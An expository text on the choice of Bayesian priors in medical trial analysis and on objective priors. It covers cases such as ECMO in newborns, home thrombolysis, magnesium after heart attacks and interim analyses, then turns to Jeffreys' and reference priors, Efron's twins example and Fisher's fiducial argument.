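One way to use the double dose as indirect evidence is to assume that the benefit is proportional to the dose and fit a straight line, as Efron did for the kidney donor. The estimated benefit of the single dose is then half that of the double dose, with the same z-value of 3.5. But if the three groups are equally large, the slope of the line depends only on the difference between the placebo and double-dose groups. The single dose would get the same favorable result even if the patients who took it had done worse than those on the placebo.

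A less rigid prior lets the effect of the single dose differ from half the effect of the double dose. Suppose experts expect it to be half, with a standard deviation equal to one standard error of the single-dose comparison. The probability that the single dose helps is then 98.5%, after allowing for the placebo group that both comparisons share. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the probability is 97.2%. Whether the single dose meets a standard of 97.5% therefore depends on how closely the experts think the effects of the two doses are related, and the company has an interest in their answer.

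The FDA's refusal is reasonable as a rule for approving doses, because some drugs do nothing below a certain dose, and patients who take too little miss the benefit of an effective treatment. But if the single dose works and has fewer side effects, the refusal exposes patients to side effects they could have avoided. Efron's forecast is a good reason to run another trial of the single dose, and a company could strengthen its case by agreeing with the regulator, before the first trial, on how the analysis will relate the doses.

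### How far a prior can move the result

Suppose a trial finds a benefit of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, and doctors consider anything above 0.4 clearly worthwhile. A sceptic has the prior N(0, 0.3²), and an enthusiast has N(0.4, 0.3²). Each prior has the same weight as the trial, so the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the trial result, at 0.3 for the sceptic and 0.5 for the enthusiast. Both posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.21.

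| Prior | Probability of any benefit | Probability of a benefit above 0.4 | Observed benefit needed for a 97.5% probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 97.7% | 75% | 0.59 |
| Sceptical | 92.1% | 32% | 0.83 |
| Enthusiastic | 99.1% | 68% | 0.43 |

All three analyses favour the treatment. They differ much more on whether the benefit is worthwhile. On this question, the flat prior gives a more favourable answer than the enthusiast's prior, because the enthusiast did not expect a benefit as large as 0.6.

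The last column shows what a company could gain by choosing the prior. An observed benefit of 0.43 has a p-value of 0.15, which would normally count as a failure. If the regulator accepted the enthusiast's prior and required a 97.5% probability of benefit, 7.5% of useless drugs would pass, compared with 2.5% under a flat prior and about 0.3% under the sceptic's prior.

### Reporting a range of priors

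Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend reporting the results for a range of priors. These should include a flat prior as a baseline, a sceptical one, an enthusiastic one, and possibly one based on doctors' opinions or earlier trials. They would keep the ordinary results in their own section of the report and put the Bayesian analyses in a section on interpretation. John Lewis, one of the commentators, considered this separation especially important for regulators, since access to enormous markets can depend on how a trial is interpreted.

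They also give a method for setting the sceptical prior, which is centred on no difference and leaves only a 5% probability that the benefit exceeds the one the trial was planned to detect. For a trial with 90% power at the 5% level, the planned effect is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors of the final estimate and 1.645 standard deviations of the prior. The prior therefore carries (1.645/3.24)², or about a quarter, as much information as the planned trial, as if a quarter of the patients had already shown no difference. The enthusiastic prior has the same spread but is centred on the planned effect. The method fails if the planners chose an unrealistically large effect, because the sceptical prior is then too wide and the data outweigh it too easily.

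The organizers of a trial should ask whether good early results would convince the sceptic, or whether poor ones would make the enthusiast give up. A British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers illustrates the second question. Ten doctors and physicists said, on average, that they would want one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5% before they used neutrons routinely. Together they put the probability of such an improvement at 26%, although earlier trials with different doses had favoured ordinary radiotherapy. After 59 deaths, the death rate was about 50% higher with neutrons. Even with the experts' hopeful prior, the probability of a worthwhile benefit was only 0.4%, and the trial stopped admitting patients.

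Marc Buyse found the gap between the experts' opinion and the earlier trials "somewhat chilling". Senn argued that the experts must have been ignorant of those trials, incoherent or confused. Spiegelhalter and colleagues answered that the experts knew about the trials but thought the new, higher-energy neutrons might do better. The experts' prior was a poor forecast, but it strengthened the case for stopping, because the data outweighed the optimism of the people most likely to object.

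Stuart Pocock, who mostly supported the proposal, found using several priors cumbersome and thought it hard to specify any prior that all parties would accept. Using a range also shifts part of the dispute to how extreme its ends should be. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of Bayesian methods for assessing medical treatments, concludes that subjective priors have predictable biases and that people should take a prior seriously only if it comes with an explicit account of the evidence behind it.

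### A heart-lung machine for newborn babies

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when a patient's lungs are failing. Robert Bartlett's team in Michigan published the first randomized trial of ECMO in newborns in 1985. The trial used a rule that made each treatment more likely to be chosen after it succeeded. Eleven babies received ECMO and survived, while the only baby who received conventional treatment died. Many doctors found a comparison with a single baby unconvincing.

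*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a second trial, in Boston. The researchers planned to randomize babies until four had died in one group and then give all later babies the other treatment. Six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived, as did all nine on ECMO. In the second phase, which had no control group, 19 of 20 babies on ECMO survived. If the treatments were equally good, the chance that all four deaths among the first 19 babies would be in the conventional group is 210/3,876, or 5.4%. Ware's test took the stopping rule into account and gave a p-value below 5%.

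Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *A Bayesian Perspective*, reanalysed the trial with several priors. Spiegelhalter and colleagues credit them with introducing the idea of a "cautious reasonable sceptic", who has no strong preference for either treatment and so considers it ethical to randomize patients. In a simple calculation with separate flat priors for the two survival rates, the data from the 19 randomized babies give a 97.7% probability that ECMO is better. A sceptic might instead start with a 50% probability that the survival rates are identical, and use the flat priors only if they differ. The same data would reduce the probability of identical rates to 23% and leave a 75% probability that ECMO is better. The sceptic could still consider another randomized trial ethical, while someone with the flat priors might not.

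Doctors in the two countries did disagree. ECMO spread quickly in the United States, but Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that the poor quality of the two early trials limited its use elsewhere. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) therefore randomized 185 babies between 1993 and 1995. Anthony (1996), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for term neonates with severe respiratory failure*, gives the trial's mortality as 30% with ECMO and 59% with conventional treatment, or roughly one more survivor for every three or four babies treated with ECMO.

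In this case, scepticism therefore counted against the better treatment. The sceptical prior helps explain why careful people could disagree after the Boston trial. It would also have supported running the British trial, which produced much stronger evidence, but more than half the babies in the British control group died. The sceptic was partly right about the size of the benefit, since the difference in survival was 40 percentage points in Boston but 29 in Britain.

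A later trial of ECMO in 249 adults with severe lung failure found a mortality of 35% with ECMO and 46% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Goligher and colleagues reanalysed the trial with a range of priors and estimated a probability of 88% to 99% that ECMO reduces mortality. None of these priors supported the conclusion that ECMO did not work, which a reader might have drawn from the non-significant result alone.

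### Clot-dissolving drugs at home

The Grampian Region Early Anistreplase Trial (GREAT), in Scotland, tested whether patients with a suspected heart attack should receive a clot-dissolving drug at home rather than in hospital. After three months, 13 of the 163 patients treated at home had died, compared with 23 of the 148 treated in hospital. The risk of death was 49% lower in the home group, with a p-value of 0.04.

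Cardiologists had good reason to doubt this figure. Large trials had found that such drugs reduced deaths by roughly 20 to 25% compared with not giving one, so giving the same drug about two hours earlier was unlikely to halve deaths. In a letter to the *British Medical Journal* in 1992, Pocock and Spiegelhalter suggested a prior in which a reduction of 15 to 20% was quite plausible, while no reduction and a reduction of 40% were both unlikely.

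The trial found a 53% reduction in the odds of death. Combining this result with a normal prior for the logarithm of the odds ratio shrinks the estimated reduction to 27%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 42%. The prior puts 95% of its probability between no reduction and a 40% reduction. It shifts the estimate so far because it carries as much information as a trial with about 235 deaths, and this trial had 36. Pocock admitted that creating a prior after seeing the data might be considered cheating, but defended the principle as a way to put numbers on common sense.

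The prior improved the estimate in this case. In 2000, Laurie Morrison and colleagues combined six randomized trials with 6,434 patients and found that treatment before reaching hospital reduced the odds of death by 17%. The shrunken estimate was much closer to this figure than the trial's own result was. The prior also had a firmer basis than the neutron experts' hopes, because it came from trials of closely related treatments and most cardiologists could see why it was reasonable.

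### Magnesium after a heart attack

Magnesium was a cheap, simple treatment for suspected heart attacks that looked very good in small trials. In 1991, Koon Teo and colleagues pooled seven of these trials. Of the 657 patients who received magnesium, 25 had died, compared with 53 of the 644 who did not, so the odds of death were more than 50% lower. A British trial of 2,316 patients, LIMIT-2, then found 24% fewer deaths. But in ISIS-4, a trial of 58,050 patients reported in 1995, mortality after five weeks was 7.64% with magnesium and 7.24% without it.

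In *Being sceptical about meta-analyses* (2002), Julian Higgins and Spiegelhalter concluded that a sceptical prior would have prevented the early enthusiasm for magnesium, but only in combination with a *random-effects* analysis, which lets the true effect differ from trial to trial. The original *fixed-effect* analysis assumed a single true effect. This assumption makes a collection of small trials look about as precise as one large trial, so a prior has less influence on the result.

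The conclusion also depends on how sceptical the prior is. Treating the patients in Teo's seven trials as one group gives a log odds ratio of −0.82, with a standard error of 0.25. A sceptic whose prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.5 and 2 would still give magnesium a 99.6% probability of reducing deaths and would expect a 42% reduction in the odds. A stricter sceptic, whose range is 0.8 to 1.25, would put the probability at 91% and expect a 13% reduction. The milder sceptic would probably have recommended magnesium, while the stricter one would have wanted a large trial.

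A prior like the stricter sceptic's would have helped by making the case for ISIS-4 clearer, but it could not have revealed what was wrong with the small trials. If researchers had left disappointing trials unpublished, for example, the data were biased, and a prior centred on zero only partly corrects for that. Some doctors argued that the patients in ISIS-4 had received magnesium too late. The MAGIC trial of 2002 tested early treatment in 6,213 high-risk patients, and mortality was 15.3% with magnesium and 15.2% with a placebo.

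A sceptical prior would have improved the estimates for home treatment and magnesium, but it would have delayed a treatment that saves newborn babies. Statisticians picked these cases because the results were surprising, so the cases do not show how often such a prior helps. The Cochrane trials are better evidence of that, and they suggest that most new treatments do less than people hope. A sceptical prior will therefore be right more often than wrong, but when it is wrong, it can delay treatments that would save lives.

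### Repeated looks at the data

A trial can last for years, and its organizers usually examine the results along the way so they can stop early if one treatment is clearly better. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, as Efron's imaginary team did, raises the type I error rate. In 1969 Armitage and two colleagues calculated how much it rises, and the second column of the table gives their figures.

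| Number of equally spaced analyses | Type I error rate | Sceptical prior that brings the rate back to 5%, as a share of the planned trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 19% | 33% |

The statistician John Whitehead pointed out that these rates also apply to a Bayesian who uses a flat prior and stops when the probability of benefit or of harm exceeds 97.5%. The two rules stop the trial at the same results.

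At a 1959 meeting in London, recorded by Savage and colleagues, Armitage accepted that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. If someone deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He asked whether a Bayesian who kept collecting data long enough could also be sure of pushing the true value far into the tail of the posterior.

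Savage replied with an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black balls and one red. An experimenter who wants to prove that most are red draws balls with replacement until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks. If most of the balls are in fact black, the chance of ever getting three ahead is (1/3)³, or 1/27, however long the experimenter keeps drawing.

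More generally, the probability of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of k in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1/k. This is because each sequence of draws that ends when the ratio first reaches k is at least k times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 under the false hypothesis, so they add up to at most 1/k under the true one.

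This reply is strong when there are two definite hypotheses. But Armitage was thinking of an effect that could have any value, and in that case Savage's guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Savage conceded that if the true effect is very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince someone with a broad prior that it is positive. He replied that such a person had considered an effect so close to zero very unlikely from the start.

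Drug regulators can't make that assumption, because they have to guard against drugs that do almost nothing. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new drugs do nothing, and that 80 of the other 100 pass their trials. With one analysis at the 5% level, about 22 useless drugs also pass, since half of the false alarms favour the drug. With five analyses, about 64 useless drugs pass, which raises their share of the drugs that pass from 22% to 44%. A Bayesian whose prior accounted for the 900 useless drugs would demand stronger evidence, and the posterior probabilities would be correct on average however often anyone looked at the data. A Bayesian with a flat prior would be misled as often as a frequentist who didn't correct for repeated analyses.

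Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, argued in 1966 that people who worry about repeated looks at the data must think the treatment may well do nothing, and should say so in the prior. If the prior gives some probability to an effect of exactly zero, an experimenter can't be sure of eventually discrediting that hypothesis. Spiegelhalter and colleagues instead use a sceptical normal prior. The last column of the table shows how strong it has to be. With five analyses, the error rate returns to 5% if the prior carries as much weight as 27% of the planned trial's data. The z-value required with this prior is about 3.0 at the first analysis, when there are few data to outweigh the prior, and 2.2 at the last.

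Whitehead objected that such priors express "the hypothetical beliefs of hypothetical individuals" and are really tools for making early stopping harder. His description fits priors chosen for their error rates. Spiegelhalter and colleagues answered that the scepticism also reflects experience, since most new treatments prove ineffective. They would not object to optional stopping if every trial's results were available, but journals prefer significant results, and a false positive from a trial that stopped early may stand for years before a full-length trial contradicts it.

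Choosing a prior this way gives up part of the original Bayesian claim that the stopping rule is irrelevant, because the organizers need to know roughly how often they will look at the data. But it lets a regulator check the error rate beforehand without sharing anyone's beliefs about the drug. Although a flat prior seems to favour neither the company nor its critics, it fails this check as soon as there is a second analysis.

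## Priors chosen by a formal rule

If neither the company's prior nor the regulator's is acceptable to everyone, analysts could use a mathematical rule to choose one. Everyone who analysed the same experiment would then start from the same prior. Statisticians call such a prior objective or uninformative because it is meant to add no information of its own. Such priors are common. When Efron edited a journal of applied statistics, about a quarter of its papers used Bayes' rule, and almost all of those relied on uninformative priors.

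### The principle of insufficient reason

The oldest such rule is the *principle of insufficient reason*, which Laplace took over from Jacob Bernoulli. It treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. For an unknown proportion p, such as the share of twins who are identical, it gives a flat prior between 0 and 1. Berger, Bernardo and Sun point out in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that Laplace argued one should find a description of the unknown in which its different values really are equally likely before applying the principle.

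Venn in the 1870s, and later Keynes and Fisher, objected that the principle of insufficient reason gives different answers when someone describes the same unknown differently. Suppose one statistician puts a flat prior on p, which lies between 0 and 1, so the probability that p is below 1/4 is 1/4. A colleague knows just as little about √p, which also lies between 0 and 1, and puts a flat prior on that instead, so the probability that √p is below 1/2 is 1/2. But √p is below 1/2 exactly when p is below 1/4, so the two statisticians have given the same event different probabilities.

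The choice matters to the couple expecting twin boys. The probability that their boys are identical depends only on the mean of p, through the formula 2E[p]/(1 + E[p]):

| Flat prior on | Mean of p | Probability that the boys are identical |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 1/3 | 50% |
| p | 1/2 | 67% |
| p² | 2/3 | 80% |

The flat prior on √p matches the answer from the doctor's birth statistics, but only by accident.

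With more data, the choice of scale matters less. In an example from Berger and colleagues with 5 successes in 30 trials, a flat prior on the success rate gives an estimate of 0.188, and a flat prior on another common scale gives 0.177. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.07, so the difference is negligible in practice, although they still find it unappealing.

### Jeffreys' prior

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same result on every scale, and published one in 1946. It uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how well an observation can distinguish one value of the parameter from others close to it:

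I(θ) = E[ −d²/dθ² log f_θ(x) ].

Here E denotes the average over the observations x that the model predicts when θ is the true value. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of this quantity:

π(θ) ∝ √I(θ).

For the twins, suppose each observation reveals whether one pair is identical (x = 1) or fraternal (x = 0). The log-likelihood is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p), and the negative of its second derivative is x/p² + (1 − x)/(1 − p)². Since x has mean p, the Fisher information is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), or 1/[p(1 − p)]. Jeffreys' prior is therefore proportional to p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(−1/2), which is the beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It is U-shaped, with about 20% of its probability below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, whereas a flat prior puts 10% in each of those ranges.

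To see why the scale no longer matters, let φ be another way of describing θ. The chain rule gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

The factor |dθ/dφ| also converts a probability density from the θ scale to the φ scale, so applying Jeffreys' rule to θ and then converting the prior gives the same result as applying the rule to φ directly. The statistician who works with p and the colleague who works with √p now both assign a probability of 1/3 to p being below 1/4.

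They agree only because they have the same experiment in mind. Suppose a doctor plans to record ten pairs of twins and finds that three are identical. Jeffreys' prior gives an estimate of 0.318 for p. If the doctor had instead planned to stop at the third identical pair, and that was the tenth pair recorded, the Fisher information and therefore the prior would be different, and the estimate would be 0.286. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so anyone with a fixed prior would ignore the doctor's plan. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, accepts that objectivity requires such violations of the likelihood principle and says they tend to be extremely minor. The difference here is small compared with the posterior standard deviation, which is about 0.13.

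### The twins without the doctor's figure

Efron used the twins to show what happens when a formal rule replaces real information. In his 2012 lecture, he gave the probability that the boys were identical as 61.4% with a flat prior and 58.6% with Jeffreys' prior, but in his 2013 article in *Science*, he gave it as 2/3 with a flat prior.

If p is known, the probability that two boys are identical is 2p/(1 + p). Averaging this over the flat prior gives the first figure:

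∫₀¹ 2p/(1 + p) dp = 2 ∫₀¹ [1 − 1/(1 + p)] dp = 2(1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.614.

Under Jeffreys' prior, if p = sin²t, then t is uniform between 0 and π/2. The average of 1/(1 + sin²t) over that range is 1/√2, so the answer is 2(1 − 1/√2), or about 0.586.

Both calculations leave out the scan's evidence about p. Including it means weighting each value of p by (1 + p)/4, which again gives 2E[p]/(1 + E[p]). Both priors are symmetrical around 1/2, so E[p] is 1/2 and the answer is 2/3 for each.

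Imagine a large number of countries in which the share of identical twins is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If someone picks a country at random and then picks a pair of twin boys from it, the boys will be identical 61.4% of the time. If the person instead picks any twin pregnancy in the country, and continues only if the scan shows two boys, the boys will be identical two thirds of the time, because countries with more identical twins produce more pairs of boys. This procedure matches the couple's situation, so 2/3 is the correct answer under both priors. The lecture found a contrast between Laplace and Jeffreys because it left out this effect. The two priors give different answers for two couples who are both expecting twin boys. The probability that both pairs are identical is 57% with the flat prior and 63% with Jeffreys'.

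A formal rule still requires someone to decide which experiment it applies to. The beta(1/2, 1/2) prior is Jeffreys' prior for an observation that reveals whether twins are identical, but a scan reveals only their sexes. For a scan, the Fisher information is 1/(1 − p²), which gives a prior with a mean of 2/π and raises the probability that the boys are identical to 78%.

### The dispute over Efron's example

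Efron concluded that an uninformative prior is not neutral, and that scientists should check results based on one by other methods, usually frequentist ones. Amrhein, Roth and Korner-Nievergelt (2013), in *Comment on "Bayes' Theorem in the 21st Century" by Bradley Efron*, objected that his 2/3 came from fixing p at 0.5, not from a uniform distribution. Blais makes the same criticism in *Laplace and Twins* and gives 0.614 as the proper result. Both papers are mistaken about the arithmetic, because a fixed value of 0.5 and a uniform prior have the same mean and so give the same answer for one couple. Lewis, who criticizes Efron on other grounds in *Battle of the Bayes*, also gets 2/3 from a uniform prior.

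Amrhein and his co-authors dropped that objection from their 2015 version but kept a broader one. In *Identical twins and Bayes' theorem in the 21st century*, they argue that Efron merely changed a term on one side of an equation and found that the other side changed too. They say this would happen with any equation and reveals little about the analysis of real data. They underrate the scan, which is an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, but they are right that the example exaggerates the prior's influence in larger studies. If the couple also knew of 30 other pairs of twins, ten of them identical, the flat prior would give a 51% probability that their own twins are identical.

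Neither referee approved the article. Michael McCarthy of the University of Melbourne rejected both versions, although he thought the calculations in the second appeared technically correct. Gelman, the other referee, pointed to his own exercise about Elvis Presley, which uses actual birth rates. Downey (2020), in *The Elvis problem revisited*, uses the figures for 1935, the year Elvis was born. For problems about twins, looking up the statistics is plainly better than using any rule for expressing ignorance.

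Bunn (2013), in *The Bayes wars in Science*, defends the flat prior, but only for someone who would be equally unsurprised by any value of p. A person who had met many more fraternal than identical twins would be wrong to use it. Bunn also says that Efron's advice to check the answer by frequentist methods is meaningless, because frequentists refuse to give a probability that the boys are identical. This objection is reasonable for the twins, but when the result is an interval, a statistician can check how often intervals calculated in the same way contain the true value.

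### Two questions about 22 students

Efron made such a comparison with the marks of the 22 students, for which Neyman's 90% interval for the correlation θ ran from 0.164 to 0.717. Jeffreys' prior for a correlation is proportional to 1/(1 − θ²). The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior is *improper*, meaning it is not a probability distribution. Multiplying it by the likelihood still gives a posterior with a finite area. The middle 90% of that posterior runs from 0.164 to 0.718, almost identical to Neyman's interval.

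A 1963 proof by Bernard Welch and H. W. Peers explains the agreement. They showed that, in ordinary problems with a single unknown, one-sided intervals based on Jeffreys' prior have the stated frequentist coverage, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows. With other priors, the error generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A Bayesian can therefore say that a 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the unknown, and a sceptic who rejects all priors can treat almost the same interval as a 90% confidence interval.

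Efron calls the correlation a misleadingly easy case. The usual model for pairs of marks, the bivariate normal distribution, has five unknowns: two means, two variances and a covariance. But the distribution of the sample correlation depends only on the true correlation, so the analysis needs only one unknown. In most problems the other unknowns do not drop out. Statisticians call them *nuisance parameters* because the model needs them even though they are not of interest. A Bayesian handles them by putting a prior on all the unknowns together and then averaging over the nuisance parameters.

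His harder example is the *eigenratio*. Plotting each student's two marks as a point on a graph gives a roughly elliptical cloud. Let λ₁ be the variance along the cloud's longest direction and λ₂ the variance at right angles to it. The eigenratio is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is 1/2 for a round cloud and 1 if all the points lie on a line.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% limits with Jeffreys' prior | 90% frequentist limits |
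|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.498 | 0.164 to 0.718 | 0.164 to 0.717 |
| Eigenratio | 0.793 | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.88 |

The frequentist limits for the eigenratio come from the bootstrap, a simulation method that needs no prior. They are lower than the Bayesian limits, especially at the bottom end.

The four nuisance parameters describe the cloud's position, tilt and size, none of which affects the eigenratio. The distribution of the estimated eigenratio therefore does not depend on them in this model, although Efron says it does and attributes the difference to them. The nuisance parameters cause trouble through the prior. A cloud is round only if the two variances are equal and the covariance is zero, and a prior spread smoothly over all combinations of variances and covariance puts very little probability near that case. Such a prior favours elongated clouds and pushes the eigenratio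 up. Berger notes the same fault in a standard family of priors for variances and covariances, which forces λ₁ and λ₂ apart. In a later reply to critics, he wrote that statisticians had known for roughly 30 years that Jeffreys' prior was bad for this problem.

Jeffreys' rule can fail much more badly when there are many unknowns. Berger and colleagues consider three observations that could each fall into any of 1,000 categories. Two fall into one category and the third into another. Jeffreys' prior acts like adding half an imaginary observation to every category, or 500 in all. The two categories that contain all the real data then have a combined probability of 4/503, less than 1%. Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several unknowns in which anyone has shown the rule to be satisfactory. Jeffreys himself departed from it when both the mean and the variance of a normal distribution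 were unknown.

### Reference priors

The statistician José Bernardo proposed a different rule in 1979 and later developed it with Berger. Someone already certain of θ learns nothing from an experiment, so Bernardo looked for the prior under which a person would expect to learn the most from the data. He measured this learning by the average of log[π(θ | x)/π(θ)], which is large when the posterior tends to differ greatly from the prior. For technical reasons, he maximized this average for an experiment repeated indefinitely. The result is called a *reference prior*.

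With a single unknown, the reference prior is usually the same as Jeffreys' prior. With several, the statistician has to choose which one is of interest, and the others are called nuisance parameters. The statistician first finds a prior for the nuisance parameters at each value of the unknown of interest, then averages the nuisance parameters out and finds a prior for the unknown of interest. This avoids many of the failures of Jeffreys' rule, but the prior depends on which unknown was chosen.

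In the example with 1,000 categories and three observations, a reference prior designed for one category gives that category an expected share of (x + 1/2)/4, where x is the number of observations in it. The category with two observations gets 62.5%, which seems sensible. But each of the 998 empty categories would get 12.5% from its own reference prior, and all the shares would add up to about 126 instead of 1, so no one could hold them as a single set of beliefs. For someone interested in every category at once, Berger and his co-authors recommend a compromise that adds 1/1,000 of an observation to each. The two categories with data then get about 50% and 25%.

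### Berger's case for objective priors

Berger's argument for formal rules is largely practical. He once worked on a study of cars' fuel economy that had about 3,000 unknowns. For some of them there were effectively no data, so engineers had to supply priors. This required extensive training, and different experts' distributions almost never overlapped. Formal-rule priors covered most of the other unknowns, including the most politically contentious ones. The study concerned government regulation, and the industry needed it to appear as objective as possible.

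A psychiatrist named Mossman wanted a 95% interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease. Bayes' rule gives this probability if the frequency of the disease and the test's rates of positive results in people with and without it are known, but Mossman had only samples for each. Berger put a Jeffreys prior on each of the three proportions. A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, calculated the patient's probability for each set, and kept the middle 95% of the results, a calculation Mossman could do in a spreadsheet.

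Simulations with samples of 20 show that the method works well by frequentist standards. In three test cases, Berger's intervals missed the true value 4.7% to 5.6% of the time. The best of three standard frequentist methods missed it 3.7% to 5.3% of the time, but its intervals were longer on average. This is good evidence for using Jeffreys' prior separately on a few proportions, though not for using it on a complicated model.

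A frequentist might ask why anyone needs a prior if its merit is giving good confidence intervals. Berger and his co-authors answer with a simple example. Two measurements of an unknown number θ are each equally likely to be θ + 1 or θ − 1. If they differ, their average is exactly θ. If they agree, θ is either one below or one above them, and the statistician guesses that it is one below. This procedure is right 75% of the time overall, but it is silly to report 75% confidence once the data are in, because the answer is certain if the measurements differ and has a 50% chance of being right if they agree. A flat prior gives 100% and 50% automatically. Frequentists can get the same figures by treating the two cases separately, but in complex problems it is very hard to find the right cases to separate.

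### Objections from subjectivists and others

The journal that published Berger's article in 2006 also printed replies from subjective Bayesians. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted that his language was deliberately dramatic. Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, answered no to all three. He argued that the methods are not objective, because Berger admits that choosing a model involves judgement; not Bayesian, because the prior can depend on how the experimenter planned to collect the data; and not wise, because the word "objective" discourages people from questioning the assumptions. Someone who admits that a prior is personal has to persuade readers that it is reasonable, whereas Kadane saw a claim of objectivity as an attempt to coerce them into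 accepting the prior.

Berger replied that readers of a subjective analysis usually have to take it on trust as well. Interviews with experts are almost always too detailed for a paper to convey, and most papers give only a cursory account of them. A reader can judge a standard prior more quickly because other people have already studied how it behaves. This is a strong reply for routine work if the standard prior has been studied for the problem in question, but it would not justify using Jeffreys' prior for the eigenratio.

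Formal-rule priors can also be incoherent in de Finetti's sense. Suppose a measurement x is normally distributed around θ with a standard deviation of 1. A flat prior gives a 50% probability that θ is below x, for every x. An opponent who bets at even odds that θ is below x, but only when x is positive, will win more than half the bets in the long run. If θ is negative or zero, every positive measurement is above it, so the opponent always wins. If θ is positive, half of all measurements are above it and win the bet, while some of those below it are negative and lead to no bet. Berger thinks this standard is too strict for someone who only wants to communicate what the data show. He adds that subjective Bayesians are not fully coherent in practice either, because no one can state the infinitely many judgements that make up a complete prior.

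Greenland objects to objective Bayes on scientific grounds rather than for incoherence. He calls it "please don't bother me with the science" Bayes because it neglects what researchers know about the subject. He sees no point in finding a method that works well for every conceivable value of a parameter if the model already contains doubtful assumptions. A rule that ignores outside knowledge is least suitable in observational studies, where more data will not correct a poor prior for unknowns that the data cannot test.

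Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, say that flat or weak priors lead to "terrible inferences about things we care about", but they also consider subjective priors incoherent. The Cochrane trials support their complaint about flat priors, because a flat prior makes a barely significant result there look much more likely to be replicated than it is. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), a blog post about Berger's article, Gelman recommends using vague but proper priors and checking the model against the data. Berger warns that a vague proper prior can be just as bad as the improper prior it imitates. It can also hide the problem, because the calculation still produces an answer where the improper prior would have visibly failed.

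In their later work, Berger and colleagues concede that "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They propose that statisticians agree on conventional priors for particular problems, chosen because they contain little information and perform well in repeated use. Such a convention would stop a company from picking a prior to suit its drug, which is much of what a regulator wants. But if the convention were a flat prior, it would still overstate the benefits of most new treatments.

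## Attempts to reach Bayesian conclusions without a prior

A formal rule replaces a personal prior with a standard one, but the analyst still needs a prior. Ronald Fisher wanted to do without one. According to Efron (1998), in *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century*, Fisher believed there must be a logic of statistics that gives the correct answer to any problem, as ordinary logic does for deductions, and that it would free statisticians from the assumptions Bayesians make in advance. Savage thought this attempt had failed.

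### Savage's omelette

The joke appears in *The Foundations of Statistics Reconsidered*, a paper Savage gave at a symposium in Berkeley in 1960 and published in 1961. Sono (2003), in *統計学の基礎に関するサヴェジ氏の再考について*, a Japanese commentary on the paper, places it in the section on objectivity and subjectivity. Savage argued there that frequentists, who call themselves objective, leave a great deal to personal choice. He regarded Fisher's "fiducial" probability as an exception, and called it "a bold attempt to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs". The omelette is a probability for the unknown given the data, and the eggs are the prior. (Savage's 1954 book has an unrelated omelette, which Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, discusses: a husband has to decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be bad.)

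Savage himself had once hoped to avoid priors. In the late 1940s he studied the *minimax* rule, which chooses the method whose worst possible average loss is smallest, but by 1960 he had given up on it as a general answer. When someone estimates a proportion from n trials and the loss is the squared error, the minimax estimate adds √n/2 imaginary successes and as many imaginary failures to the data, which is one of each for 4 trials and 50 of each for 10,000. The rule therefore acts like a prior centred on one half that becomes more concentrated as the experiment gets larger, and hardly anyone would choose such a prior.

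In 2010, Efron turned Savage's criticism of Fisher, that he was trying to "make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs", into a goal. Efron wrote that the "holy grail" of statistics is to use the experience of others without subjective priors, and he credited Savage with the omelet phrase, though he changed "make" to "enjoy". Fisher's aim had been narrower. He wanted to get a probability for the unknown from a single experiment's data, without using other people's experience. In *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2010) use the phrase in a third way, for attempts to draw probabilistic conclusions from the likelihood without an informative prior.

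### Fisher's fiducial argument

Fisher learned Bayesian methods at school and used them in his first paper. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, traces his later turn against them partly to a quarrel with Karl Pearson, then the leading British statistician. In 1917, Pearson and several colleagues criticized Fisher's work on correlations and applied their own prior. Fisher complained that this prior turned an observed correlation of 0.600 into an estimate of 0.462, only 0.002 above the value they considered most probable beforehand.

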